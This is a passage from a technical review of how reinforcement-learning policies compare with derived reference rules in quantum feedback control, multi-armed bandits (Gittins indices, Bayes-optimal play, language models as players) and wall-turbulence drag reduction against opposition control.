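These plots do not establish what the networks in the 2020 study learned, because the thesis networks came from different training runs, with a stronger maximum force and a small penalty on energy added to the balancing reward. But the comparison would be easy to make quantitative. The reference force depends only on $s$, so one can plot the network's force against $s$ for the states it visits. A network that follows the linear law would give a single sloping line that flattens at the caps. Any scatter around the line would show that the network responds to something other than $s$.

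The capped steps need separate treatment because two controllers can agree on them just by pushing in the same direction. In the 2020 study, the linear law reaches the cap when $s$ is about 1.28 in the study's units, and measurement noise typically moves $s$ by about 1.3 in a single step. By this estimate, the law pushes at full strength in more than a third of all steps. Comparing the controllers on the remaining steps is more informative.

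### The quartic hill

On a quartic hill, where the potential is $-\lambda x^4$, the downhill force is proportional to the cube of position. The average of a cube is not the cube of the average. For a Gaussian distribution with variance $C$,

$$\overline{x^3} = \bar x^3 + 3C\,\bar x,$$

so the average force depends on the spread as well as on the average position. The hill also distorts the distribution, which does not stay Gaussian, and two numbers no longer describe the state. Wang and colleagues gave the network moments up to the fifth order.

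The linear law is now an approximation, and the researchers chose its coefficient by searching for good scores. The semiclassical rule treats the particle as classical, moving on a hill adjusted for the spread, and again aims to bring it to rest at the top. Damping removes part of the momentum at each step.

At balancing, the network given moments scored 13.84 and the linear law 13.45, too close to rank one above the other. Wang and colleagues explain the linear law's success by the strong measurement, which keeps the distribution narrow and nearly Gaussian. The semiclassical rule scored only 5.32, although it takes more account of the hill's true shape. This may be because the rule minimises a loss based on energy, and a quartic hill is so flat near the top that drifting away from the centre barely changes the loss at first.

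Cooling used a much weaker measurement, and the network left half as much excess energy as the best hand-made rule. This shows that its actions differ from those of the rules in states that affect the score, because a policy that always chose the same forces would have earned the same score. But the absolute differences are small. The first excited state lies 0.59 above the lowest level, and even damping left only 0.017 of excess energy. Wang similarly concluded from the thesis results that a harder task would be needed to demonstrate a significant advantage.

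A network's lead over a reference rule in cooling also depends partly on how well the rule was tuned. In the thesis, the linear law was the worst of the three hand-made rules, with an excess energy of about 0.033 in the units of the table. In the later study its excess energy was 0.014, probably because its coefficient was better chosen, while the result for damping hardly changed.

Wang did not compare actions in the quartic case because the inputs had too many dimensions to plot. But the network's force could be plotted against the linear law's force in the same states, without plotting the inputs. The residuals could then be checked against the spread and the skewness, which the linear law ignores. If they varied with the spread as the formula for $\overline{x^3}$ suggests, that would help explain why the network cools better.

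### Later experiments on learned quantum feedback

Meinerz, Trebst and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantum Cartpole*, built a version with weak measurements of both position and momentum and a continuous range of forces. They trained the estimator and the controller as separate networks and paired each with a conventional version of the other, so that they could tell poor estimation from poor control. On a quadratic hill, a learned controller using estimates from a Kalman filter, the estimator in LQG control, did as well as full LQG control. The learned estimator was usually worse than the Kalman filter, which fits the poor results of Wang and colleagues' network with raw measurements.

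On a quartic hill, the learned controller with the Kalman filter kept the particle in place about 60% longer than LQG control did, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a tie. The two studies differ in their measurements and forces, and possibly in how they fitted a linear control law to a hill with no quadratic part at its top. Networks trained on a classical model of the particle controlled the quantum particle almost as well as networks trained on it directly, so their success did not depend on learning from quantum behaviour.

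Meinerz and colleagues also recorded where the controllers kept the particle over a million time steps. LQG control kept it centred. The fully learned system, with both networks, kept it to one side on the quadratic and quartic hills, which the researchers attribute to a bias acquired in training. They nevertheless conclude that the learned strategy for the linear system is similar to the optimal one. Positions alone are weak evidence for this, because they combine the effects of the forces, the estimates and the noise. A controller with the right slope but the wrong target, like the shifted policy in the room example, would also hold the particle off-centre.

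Borah, Sarma and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement Based Feedback Quantum Control With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to bring a particle in a double well close to its lowest-energy state. Although the system was nonlinear, they had a formula for the action to use as a benchmark. It sets the control strength to $-(\overline{x^2} - 9)$, where 9 is the squared distance of each well from the centre. The formula reached an average overlap with the target state of about 85%, and the network, which received only noisy measurements, reached over 80%. When the formula received noisy measurements instead of $\overline{x^2}$, the overlap fell to about 42%, even with averaging over 1,000 copies of the system. The network must therefore do more than apply the formula to each noisy reading. It may average out the noise and then apply a similar formula, or it may follow a different rule.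 Plotting its control strength against $\overline{x^2}$, which is available in the simulation, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

*Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (Bukov and Marquardt, 2026) describes a 2023 laboratory experiment that comes closer to showing a policy directly. A network learned to reset a superconducting circuit to its lowest energy level, responding to each measurement in less than a microsecond. The experimenters mapped the probability of each control pulse against the measurement signal. The map shows where the network switches from one pulse to another, and these boundaries could be compared with those of a derived rule. Bukov and Marquardt call interpretable control policies a "crucial frontier", and *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists explaining a model's choices in quantum control among the field's short-term goals.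 The policy in *Continuous Quantum Feedback Control via Kraus-Parameterized Belief Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls a qubit using an explicit estimate of its quantum state, which could make the comparison easier. A derived law could take the same estimate as its input, so any difference between the two actions would come from the control rule and not from the estimation.

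## Bandit-playing networks compared with Bayes-optimal play

The quantum controllers had to act on a state they could only estimate. Bandit games pose the same problem in a form simple enough to solve exactly. A bandit is a slot machine with several levers, or arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The player has a limited number of pulls and must decide how many to use for finding the best arm.

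Mikulik and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained networks on many such games and compared their play with optimal play. They also examined whether a network's memory holds the same information as an optimal player's.

### Why counts are enough

An optimal player starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the payout probabilities before the first pull. In one of the DeepMind games every payout probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). If an arm has payout probability $\theta$, the probability of a particular record with $s$ wins and $f$ losses is

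$$\theta^s(1-\theta)^f,$$

whatever order they came in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this expression. The result is Beta($1+s$, $1+f$), and the expected payout of the next pull is its mean, $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. The order of the results has dropped out. For two arms the whole belief state is just four counts.

The best arm to pull is sometimes the one with the lower expected payout. Suppose arm A has won 10 times and lost 8, the player has never tried arm B, and two pulls are left. A's expected payout is 11/20, or 0.55, and B's is 0.5.

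Pulling A first earns 1.10 on average over the two pulls. A's expected payout afterwards is either 0.571 or 0.524, so the player stays with A in both cases. Pulling B first earns 0.5 on average. If B pays out, its expected payout rises to 2/3 and the player pulls it again, and otherwise the player goes back to A. The total is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108.$$

B is therefore the better first pull. With only one pull left, A would be better, because the player would have no later pull in which to use what they learned from B.

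### Gittins indices

Working backwards from the last pull takes a lot of computation when there are many arms, because the number of possible sets of counts grows quickly. John Gittins found a way to assess each arm separately when the game never ends and later payouts are discounted.

Imagine a choice between one arm and a machine that pays a fixed amount $\lambda$ on every pull. For an arm with Beta parameters $a$ and $b$, the best attainable value is

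$$V(a,b) = \max\left\{\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma},\;\; \frac{a + \gamma\,[\,a\,V(a+1,b) + b\,V(a,b+1)\,]}{a+b}\right\}.$$

The player can either take a fixed payment $\lambda$ forever or pull the arm once and then decide again. The arm's Gittins index is the value of $\lambda$ at which the two options are equally good. *The Gittins Index* (2025) proves that, for independent arms, a policy is optimal if and only if it always pulls an arm with the highest index. The indices have no simple formula, but *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) provides free software to calculate them for the two kinds of payout that Mikulik and colleagues used.

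*Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry, reproduces some values from Gittins' 1979 paper for a discount factor of 0.75. The numbers it labels as wins and losses are actually the Beta parameters, which are one higher than the win and loss counts. An untried arm has an index of 0.621. An arm with two wins and two losses has the same expected payout of 0.5, but its index is only 0.555 because there is less left to learn about it. An arm with two wins and one loss has an index of 0.661, so an impatient player prefers it to the untried arm. At a discount factor of 0.95, the order reverses, with an index of about 0.76 for the untried arm and about 0.74 for the arm with two wins and one loss.

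Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.95 as their reference, but their games ended after 20 pulls, and the optimality theorem doesn't cover games with a deadline. In the example above, untried arm B still has the higher index on the last pull, when A is the better choice. The reference is therefore slightly suboptimal for the actual game. An exact reference would have taken little computation, since two arms and 20 pulls allow only 10,626 sets of counts. Jacko (2019) surveys this version of the problem, with a fixed number of pulls and no discounting.

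### Comparing the behaviour

The study covered 14 tasks. Four were two-armed bandits, and in the other ten the network had to predict the next observation, such as the next flip of a coin with unknown bias. The networks were recurrent, so they carried a memory from one step to the next. Each episode used a new task drawn from the prior, and the weights stayed fixed during the episode, so a network could adapt to a particular coin or bandit only through its memory. Training took 10 million steps for the prediction tasks and 100 million for the bandits.

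In the prediction tasks, the training loss was minus the logarithm of the probability that the network had given to the actual observation. Let $p_t$ be the prediction of an optimal Bayesian at step $t$ and $q_t$ the network's. Given the history, the next observation $x_t$ really does have the distribution $p_t$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q_t(x_t)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log p_t(x_t)] = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\big].$$

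The network's loss exceeds the minimum by its average KL divergence from the optimal prediction. The sum of divergences that Mikulik and colleagues report is therefore also a reward gap, and a network can reach the minimum only by making the Bayes-optimal predictions.

The bandit comparison used total rewards, calculated with the true payout probabilities to remove some of the luck. The deadline makes it possible for a network to slightly beat the index policy, but the comparison took the absolute value of the difference, so such a network would look the same as one that fell slightly short.

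The researchers ran 500 test episodes for each of ten separately trained networks per task and describe the trained networks as virtually indistinguishable from the optimal players. The ten networks behaved differently early in training, but all ended up close to optimal play. As a control, the researchers trained memoryless networks that received only a window of recent observations. Short windows hurt performance badly. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode almost made up for the missing memory, while on others performance levelled off below that of the recurrent networks.

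The conference reviewers of Mikulik and colleagues' paper were less surprised that the networks matched Bayes-optimal play. One pointed out that a large enough network should find the Bayes-optimal policy when trained on the objective that policy maximises. The same reviewer thought the most surprising result was how much training such simple games needed.

### Mapping one memory onto another

In the second comparison, Mikulik and colleagues tested whether each state of one player corresponds to a state of the other. In a two-armed game, the optimal player's state consists of four numbers and the network's memory consists of 512. They paired the states that the two players reached after the same pulls and payouts. They reduced the network's memory to as many principal components as the optimal player's state has numbers, then trained a second, smaller network to map one player's state to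 the other's.

The state error is the distance between the mapped state and the real one on new episodes. The output error is how much the receiving player's output, when it is given the mapped state on those episodes, differs from the original player's output. A low state error alone means little, because a random recurrent network keeps a jumbled record of everything that has happened, and a flexible map can extract the counts from it. The untrained networks often had state errors about as low as those of the trained networks.

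A low output error in the direction from the network to the optimal player means that one can read the network's memory as a set of counts and predict its behaviour from them. Both errors were low in this direction after training.

Mapping in the opposite direction, from the counts to the network's state, requires the counts to determine that state. This fails if the network's memory differs between heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, because both sequences give the optimal player the same counts, and a map from the counts can produce only one memory for both. Mikulik and colleagues found output errors in this direction that were too large to neglect. They suspect that the networks store more information than they need, since training does not reward a compact memory.

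Some of the error could also come from the procedure. When the researchers put a mapped state into the network, they set the principal components they had left out to their average values. The components they kept accounted for 90 to 97% of the variance in the trained bandit networks' memories, but the remainder may have affected the choice of arm.

### Repeating the test on harder tasks

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the mapping test with a wider range of tasks. They compared a standard recurrent network with one that also learned to predict the next observation and reward. In the predictive network, the part that chose actions received only a short summary of the history, which the network learned only from making these predictions. The standard network had a summary layer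 of the same size.

The tasks include a bandit whose reward probabilities change over time and a game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The player can give up some reward for unreliable hints before opening a door, and in the harder version the tiger sometimes moves. In the oracle bandit, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh arm gives less on average than the rest, but its reward reveals which arm gives 5. In a small control task, the network sets the speed of a cart and has to infer from noisy rewards which end of a track is the goal.

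The table gives the mean squared error when mapping the optimal player's belief to the network's summary layer, which was the difficult direction in the earlier study.

| Task | Standard network | Predictive network | Return close to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 | Both |
| Changing bandit, similar arms | 0.024 | 0.011 | Both |
| Moving tiger, hints 70% accurate | 0.071 | 0.023 | Predictive only |
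| Oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | Predictive only |
| Cart with hidden goal | 0.305 | 0.132 | Both |

In three of these tasks, both networks earned close to the optimal return, although their summaries matched the optimal belief to different degrees. In the oracle bandit, the standard network learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't consistently use the information it gained.

The recurrent layer that feeds the summary matches the optimal belief much less closely than the summary does. In the predictive network, this layer's error was 0.214 for the two-armed bandit and 0.393 for the oracle bandit. The standard network had a lower error on the two-armed bandit, 0.114, but the predictive network had the lower error in this layer on the other four tasks in the table. So the predictive network also retains more information than it needs, but its summary contains less of the excess.

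The output error matters because mapped states can be close to the real ones on average and still produce the wrong behaviour. This happened when Kuo and colleagues removed a penalty that keeps the predictive network's summary compact. On the oracle bandit, the state error barely changed, at 0.026, but the output error rose from 0.03 to 0.59.

### Games outside the training set

A reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper objected that the networks were tested on the same kinds of task they were trained on, and suspected that the extra information in their memories would cause problems on other kinds. The study includes a mild test of this, in which networks trained on 20-step episodes still played well when episodes lasted 30 steps.

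A network that matches the Bayes-optimal reference perfectly can still make poor decisions on tasks that differ from its training tasks. One of the DeepMind prediction tasks used coins from a Beta(1, 5) prior, which makes heads rare. After seeing 10 heads in 20 flips of a fair coin, an optimal player for that prior predicts heads with probability 11/26, or 0.42. A network that does the same has applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule is wrong for fair coins. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the general point that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty. Interpreting a network's errors on new tasks therefore requires two references, one for the training prior and one for the new tasks.

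Kuo and colleagues tested whether a better summary helps on changed tasks. They took networks trained on the moving tiger with 70% accurate hints and tested them with 80% accurate hints. The predictive network averaged a return of -15.9, close to optimal, while the standard network averaged -25.6. But the standard network had already fallen short on the original task, so the difference doesn't isolate its ability to generalise. The same problem affects their other test, in which the predictive network adapted faster to an oracle bandit with new target arms.

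### Transformers that use more than the counts

Transformers can access the whole history instead of compressing it into a memory. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to identify the best arm from a record of earlier pulls. The ideal output for this training objective gives each arm the posterior probability that it is the best one. Choosing arms with those probabilities is Thompson sampling, which earns good rewards but isn't optimal. In the earlier example, it would pull untried arm B 45% of the time whether one or two pulls remained, even though B is the right choice only when two remain.

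Chen and colleagues tested whether the transformers played as Bayesians without knowing what prior the models had learned. For any prior, a Bayesian player with the right model of the payouts must treat two records with the same counts and total payouts alike. They took records from 5,000 simulated bandits, sorted each by payout, and compared the transformer's choices before and after sorting. For games with continuous payouts, they also replaced the individual payouts with others that had the same average. The choice probabilities differed systematically in every test. The p-values were at most 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-300}$.

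With 5,000 bandits, a small but consistent difference can produce a tiny p-value, so these numbers don't show how much the choices changed. The sorting test is also partly a test on unfamiliar inputs, because a record with all its payouts in rising order is unlike almost anything in training. To see whether order was the main problem, Chen and colleagues built transformers that cannot detect order. These necessarily passed the sorting test, but still failed when the individual payouts changed.

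A further test relies on the fact that Bayesians cannot expect their beliefs to shift in a particular direction. Arm A's expected payout of 0.55 will rise to 0.571 or fall to 0.524 after its next pull, but the probability-weighted average of the two is still 0.55. The same holds for the probability that A is the best arm. Chen and colleagues trained two variants that also predict payouts, had them generate imaginary continuations of a game, and checked whether the average choice probabilities stayed the same. They almost always drifted. For one variant, they drifted in 13 of 15 tests on one type of bandit and in all tests on the others. That variant still earned almost the same as Thompson sampling on bandits with Gaussian payouts. Each setting used only one starting record, so the drift may be larger or smaller from other starting records.

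### Language models as players

General-purpose language models have no training prior for a particular game, but one can state the rules in the prompt and compute the best play from them. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, did this with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked at random, and then names the biased one. Each red from a button multiplies the odds that it is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each green multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5), so the counts of reds and greens for each button are again sufficient to compute the odds.

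Exact dynamic programming shows that the best strategy is to sample the available button that is most likely to be biased, and at the end to name the most likely one overall. This strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. Human participants and the best language models, including GPT-5 mini, both succeeded in about 61%.

The researchers divided the shortfall into two parts by replacing each player's final answer with the best answer given the evidence that player had collected. The resulting improvement measures how much the player lost by using its evidence badly, and the remaining gap to the optimum measures how much it lost by sampling badly.

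Longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models used their evidence as well as humans or better. Every model lost more than humans did from poor sampling, and the difference was significant in all but one of the 36 model conditions. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost independently of the evidence. These results are for GPT-5-generation models and may not hold for later ones.

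*Failing to Explore* (2026) found a similar weakness in search tasks, where simple hand-written strategies consistently beat the language models. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, often settled on a local maximum early and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby.

Training language models on bandits improves their play, although it can teach them to stop exploring too soon. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning generalised to games six times longer than those in training. Some models that learned to imitate a standard exploration rule, upper confidence bound, often earned more than the rule, partly by giving up on an arm after a few bad results. The rule isn't Bayes-optimal, so beating it doesn't show how close the models came to the best possible play. Computing the optimum for the same games would show whether giving up early was good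 play on average or only less wasteful than the rule.

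## Drag-reducing networks compared with opposition control

Most networks in the earlier cases matched their references or did somewhat worse. Networks that reduce drag along a wall clearly outperform their reference, opposition control, which is based on a physical argument and is not optimal. The comparison therefore has to establish what the networks do differently.

### Turbulence and skin friction

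Fluid in contact with a wall sticks to it, while fluid further away flows past. The resulting drag, called skin friction, depends on how steeply the speed rises with distance from the wall, and turbulence makes this rise steeper. Vortices aligned with the flow carry fast fluid towards the wall (sweeps) and slow fluid away from it (ejections). They leave long streaks of fast and slow fluid, which become unstable, break up and produce new vortices.

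Researchers usually study this in a simulated channel with a constant flow rate. Let $u'$ be the streamwise velocity at a point minus the average at that height, and $v'$ the vertical velocity, positive away from the wall. Sweeps have positive $u'$ and negative $v'$, ejections the reverse, so both make the product $u'v'$ negative. In a channel of half-height $h$, the balance of forces at height $y$ is

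$$\tau_w\left(1-\frac{y}{h}\right) = \mu\,\frac{dU}{dy} - \rho\,\overline{u'v'},$$

where $\tau_w$ is the friction per unit area of wall, $\mu$ the viscosity, $\rho$ the density and $U$ the average velocity at that height. Multiplying by $1-y/h$ and averaging from the wall to the centre gives

$$\tau_w = \frac{3\mu U_b}{h} + 3\int_0^1 (1-\eta)\left(-\rho\,\overline{u'v'}\right)d\eta, \qquad \eta = \frac{y}{h},$$

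with $U_b$ the average velocity over the whole channel. The first term is the friction of a laminar flow at the same flow rate. The second is the contribution of turbulence, and it weights sweeps and ejections more heavily the closer they are to the wall. Fukagata and colleagues published this identity in 2002, and Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction*, use a version of it to locate where a controller removes friction.

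Heights near the wall are usually given in wall units, which are multiples of a small length set by the viscosity and the friction. The friction Reynolds number is the half-height of the channel in wall units. Most of the studies use a value of about 180, at which 15 wall units is 8% of the half-height. At this value, a laminar flow would have 73.9% less drag than the turbulent flow, according to Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues (2023) in *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows*.

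### Opposition control and its limits

Choi, Moin and Kim proposed opposition control in 1994. A controller measures the vertical velocity at a fixed height $y_s$ and applies the opposite velocity at the wall directly below, by blowing or suction:

$$a(x,z,t) = -\alpha\,v'(x,y_s,z,t),$$

where $x$ and $z$ give the position on the wall and $\alpha$ is usually 1. The actions average to zero over the wall, so the controller adds no fluid overall. Between the wall and the measuring height, the imposed motion and the natural motion roughly cancel. This creates what Hammond and colleagues called a virtual wall, a surface that little fluid crosses, which keeps the sweeps away from the real wall.

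Researchers found the best height by trial, since the argument does not determine it. Measuring at 15 wall units cuts drag by about 25% in many simulations, and measuring at 10 is less effective. Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues (2023), in *Drag-Reduction Strategies in Wall-Bounded Turbulent Flows Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tried a height of 30. At that height, opposition control increased the drag in their larger channel, because the vertical velocity so far from the wall is a poor indicator of the structures near it.

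Better control is possible with much more computation. In 2001, Bewley, Moin and Temam used the whole flow field to optimise the blowing and suction over a short period ahead. Their method simulates the flow forwards, then runs an adjoint simulation backwards to find how each action later affects the quantity being minimised, and repeats this until the actions stop improving. It reduced drag by more than 50% and could make the flow laminar. But every decision requires many simulations, and the adjoint becomes unstable if the period is much longer than about 100 viscous time units. Sonoda and colleagues note that making the period almost zero gives an explicit formula, known as suboptimal control, which takes little computation but is less effective.

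The networks receive data from only one plane of the flow, so the full-field computation would not be a fair reference for their actions. Opposition control is a weaker strategy but a better match for the networks' inputs, because it uses the same plane or part of it.

### A policy that fits in one picture

Sonoda and colleagues gave their network two inputs for each point on the wall, $u'$ and $v'$ at a height of 15 wall units. The network had one hidden layer of eight nodes and 33 adjustable weights, which were the same for every point. They trained it with DDPG, the algorithm that Chaouki and colleagues used for trading, and penalized friction. The action could not exceed the friction velocity, which is the unit of velocity in wall units.

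The researchers first checked whether the training method could find opposition control. They gave a linear policy only the vertical velocity, which left a single coefficient to learn. The coefficient settled close to -1, the value earlier studies had found to be best, and drag fell by about as much as under opposition control. So when networks with more freedom later did something different, it was probably not because training had failed to find the simple rule.

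Because the full policy has only two inputs, Sonoda and colleagues could map its action for every combination of them. They did this for four networks with different activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied at each node. The map for opposition control changes gradually from blowing to suction as $v'$ rises and does not change with $u'$. All four learned maps instead jump between nearly full blowing and nearly full suction. In two of them, the boundary between blowing and suction is tilted, so the wall blows under fast, descending fluid and sucks under slow, rising fluid. In the other two, the boundary is almost vertical, so the action depends almost entirely on $u'$.

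The two networks that relied mostly on $u'$ each cut drag by 35% in the larger test channel. The two with tilted boundaries cut it by 31% and 27%, compared with 23% for opposition control.

Guastoni and colleagues drew the same kind of map for their own networks, using a different flow solver and a friction Reynolds number of 180 instead of 150. Their policies also responded mainly to the streamwise velocity, with suction under slow fluid and blowing under fast fluid. This held at measurement heights of both 10 and 15. Because two groups found the same pattern, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

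### Testing the features one at a time

The learned maps differ from opposition control in that they switch sharply and use the streamwise velocity. To find out which difference reduces the drag, Sonoda and colleagues wrote simple rules by hand and ran them in the larger channel. One family sets the action to a multiple of $u'$, capped at the friction velocity, so a larger multiple makes the switch sharper.

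| Multiple of $u'$ | Drag reduction |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 32% |
| Full switch | 37% |

Sharpening makes rules that use the vertical velocity less effective. Opposition control achieves 23% drag reduction, but a rule that switches fully according to the sign of $v'$ achieves only 9%. So the sharp switch helps only when the rule uses the streamwise velocity.

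In another experiment they kept the full switch and tilted the boundary between blowing and suction. The wall blows if $\epsilon u' - v'$ is positive and sucks if it is negative, so a larger $\epsilon$ gives more weight to the streamwise velocity. The drag reduction rose from 9% at $\epsilon = 0$ to 17% at 0.125, 27% at 0.25 and 34% at 1, and it reached 37% when the rule used only the streamwise velocity.

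The 37% drag reduction that Sonoda and colleagues report as their best result came from a handwritten rule that blows at full strength under fluid moving faster than average and sucks at full strength under slower fluid. No trained network did as well in the larger channel. The researchers drew a hypothesis from the networks' maps, simplified it and obtained a better controller, which is strong evidence that they had identified the part of the policy that matters.

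The two extreme switching rules would look alike by some measures of agreement, even though one cuts drag by 37% and the other by 9%. Tonti and Vinuesa (2026), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Reveals Energy-Efficient Control Strategies for Turbulent Drag Reduction*, count sweeps and ejections at 84% of points in an uncontrolled flow. At those points $u'$ and $v'$ have opposite signs, so the two rules choose the same direction there before the control takes effect.

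Under the sharply switching policies, the blowing and suction soon form a wave that is nearly uniform across the channel and exactly as long as the simulated domain. Some waves of this kind reduce drag without any measurement of the flow, so Sonoda and colleagues also tested whether the wave alone explained the reduction. When they replayed only the wave, the drag hardly fell, so the reduction depends on responding to the flow at each point.

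With a small penalty on strong actions, the network did almost nothing when both velocities were close to average, much like the trading agents in their no-trade band. With larger penalties, the map resembled opposition control, and Sonoda and colleagues conclude that opposition control can be considered optimal when strong actions are heavily penalised. Their results don't fully support this. The two networks with the largest penalties cut drag by only 7% and 14% in the larger channel, so they had not learned opposition control at full strength. Testing opposition control under the same penalised reward would show whether it scores higher than these networks.

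### Small channels and larger ones

Simulating turbulence takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually train the networks in a channel just large enough to sustain it. In Guastoni and colleagues' small channel, which has room for only one slow streak, their best-known policy cut drag by 43%, compared with 26% for opposition control. In a channel about nine times larger in area, the same policy cut drag by 30% and opposition control cut it by 20%. These figures are averages over six starting flows and leave out the energy that the blowing and suction require. Some training runs never produced a policy that reduced drag.

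The policy's drag reduction was 13 percentage points lower in the larger channel, a drop that exceeded its remaining advantage over opposition control. Guastoni and colleagues suggest that this was because the policy had not encountered interacting streaks in training. Measuring at a height of 10 gave a 35% reduction in the small channel but 28.8% in the larger one, so most of the apparent benefit of the greater height also disappeared.

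Control also changes the flow. Under opposition control, the velocities at the measuring height vary less, but sweeps and ejections still dominate. Under the learned policy, the streamwise fluctuations shrink, the vertical fluctuations grow, and the four combinations of their signs become more evenly distributed. How closely the two controllers agree therefore depends on which flow the states are taken from.

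### Correlating the wall action with several signals

Many networks have too many inputs for a single map to show their actions. In *Reinforcement-learning-based control of turbulent channel flows at high Reynolds numbers*, Zhou, Zhang and Zhu (2025) trained networks whose action at each point depends on a 7 × 7 patch of streamwise velocities, without the vertical velocity. They rewarded the networks for reducing the energy of the turbulent motion rather than the drag. The table shows the percentage drag reduction when the network could blow and suck at up to one, two or three times the friction velocity.

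| Friction Reynolds number | Opposition control | Network, limit 1 | Network, limit 2 | Network, limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 24.0 | 24.9 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| 550 | 22.0 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 1000 | 18.5 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 27.7 |

With a limit of one, the networks performed about as well as opposition control, so much of their advantage depended on being able to act more strongly. That does not explain the earlier results, because the networks of Sonoda and colleagues and of Guastoni and colleagues outperformed opposition control within the same limit.

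Stronger action also uses more energy. At a Reynolds number of 1000, the network with the widest range saved 4.7 units of pumping power for each unit it used, compared with 9.2 for opposition control. After subtracting the power used for control, the network saved about 21.8% of the original pumping power and opposition control saved about 16.5%.

To find out what this network does, Zhou and colleagues plotted joint distributions, which show how often each value of the wall action occurs with each value of another signal. Under opposition control, the wall action would have a correlation of exactly -1 with vertical velocity, and every point would lie on a falling diagonal. The network's correlation with vertical velocity was only -0.10. Its correlation with streamwise velocity was 0.71, and it mostly applied blowing under fast fluid and suction under slow fluid. The researchers interpret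 this as direct control of sweeps and ejections, and note that Lee and colleagues had found a similar pattern in networks that measured friction at the wall.

Here the disagreement with the reference is more informative than a high correlation would be. The correlation of -0.10 rules out opposition control, and the correlation of 0.71 with another signal suggests what the network follows instead. Closure-RL reported correlations with only one reference, and a sharpening filter might have correlated with it about as well. Testing several candidate signals makes it less likely that a policy is matched to the wrong one.

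Even so, the correlation of 0.71 partly reflects the design, because the streamwise velocity was the network's only input. The network's output could hardly have followed the vertical velocity, except where that can be inferred from the streamwise pattern. The maps by Sonoda and colleagues and by Guastoni and colleagues are better evidence that networks rely on one velocity more than the other, since those networks received both and their outputs depended mostly on one.

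The value of 0.71 also does not show the shape of the response. If $u'$ has a Gaussian distribution, a rule that switches fully on its sign has a correlation with it of

$$\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80,$$

although $u'$ determines the action completely. A gradual rule with some random scatter could have the same correlation. The joint distribution can distinguish them, because a switching rule concentrates the points at the two limits.

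Correlations with several signals are hard to interpret separately when the signals are correlated with each other. Let $r$ be the correlation between $u'$ and $v'$ in the controlled flow. If the action follows $u'$ with scatter unrelated to $v'$, its correlation with $v'$ should be $0.71\,r$, where 0.71 is its correlation with $u'$. The measured -0.10 fits this if $r$ is about -0.14. If $r$ were -0.4, the expected correlation would be -0.28, and the measured value would mean that, for a given streamwise velocity, the wall tends to push with the vertical flow instead of against it. Regressing the action on both velocities would separate the two effects.

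The network's action also changes the signals it receives. Blowing from the wall pushes the fluid above it upwards, which can hide a tendency to blow under descending fluid. Maps like those of Sonoda and colleagues avoid this problem because they are made by evaluating the network on chosen inputs, without simulating the flow.

### One policy before and after refinement

Cavallazzi and colleagues studied a larger network with 48,833 weights, a memory, and both velocities over a small area as input. The version they kept cut drag by 26.8% in the small training channel. In a channel with 16 times the area, it cut drag by 19.0%, less than the 22.5% of opposition control. They then refined it in the larger channel with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to all the weights, runs a complete simulation for each variant, and shifts the weights towards the variants that score best.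 After eight rounds, the drag reduction was 25.7%.

Cavallazzi and colleagues plotted the average action for each combination of $u'$ and $v'$ before and after the refinement. After the refinement, the average action varied mainly with $u'$. They describe the original policy as something like opposition control "applied imperfectly", and the refined one as a controller that tracks the streaks.

Their correlations support the second description better than the first. For the learned controllers, before and after refinement, they report a correlation with streamwise velocity of about 0.5 to 0.6, two to four times as large as the one with vertical velocity. So the original policy already followed streamwise velocity more closely than vertical velocity, and refinement increased the difference. Drag reduction also improved, but refinement could change every weight at once, so the comparison does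 not prove that the larger difference caused the improvement. Sonoda and colleagues' hand-written rules test this more directly.

The refined policy resembles other rules that researchers have derived. Cavallazzi and colleagues point out that in 2004 Fukagata and Kasagi asked which action would suppress the product $u'v'$ near the wall, and obtained a law aligned with the streamwise friction at the wall. Kawagoe and colleagues proposed related laws in 2019 from a linear analysis of the flow. Like the refined network, the 2004 law breaks up the long streaks, although it reduces drag only modestly. These laws would also be natural references for the learned actions. A high correlation with one of them would connect the policy to a derivation, which the correlation with $u'$ alone does not do.

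Refinement can also produce policies that exploit the simulation. When Cavallazzi and colleagues removed the penalties for rough and strong actions, the search produced a large travelling wave whose length matched the channel. Its net energy saving was 28.6% in the short runs used for selection but only 25.8% in longer ones, no better than the penalised policy's.

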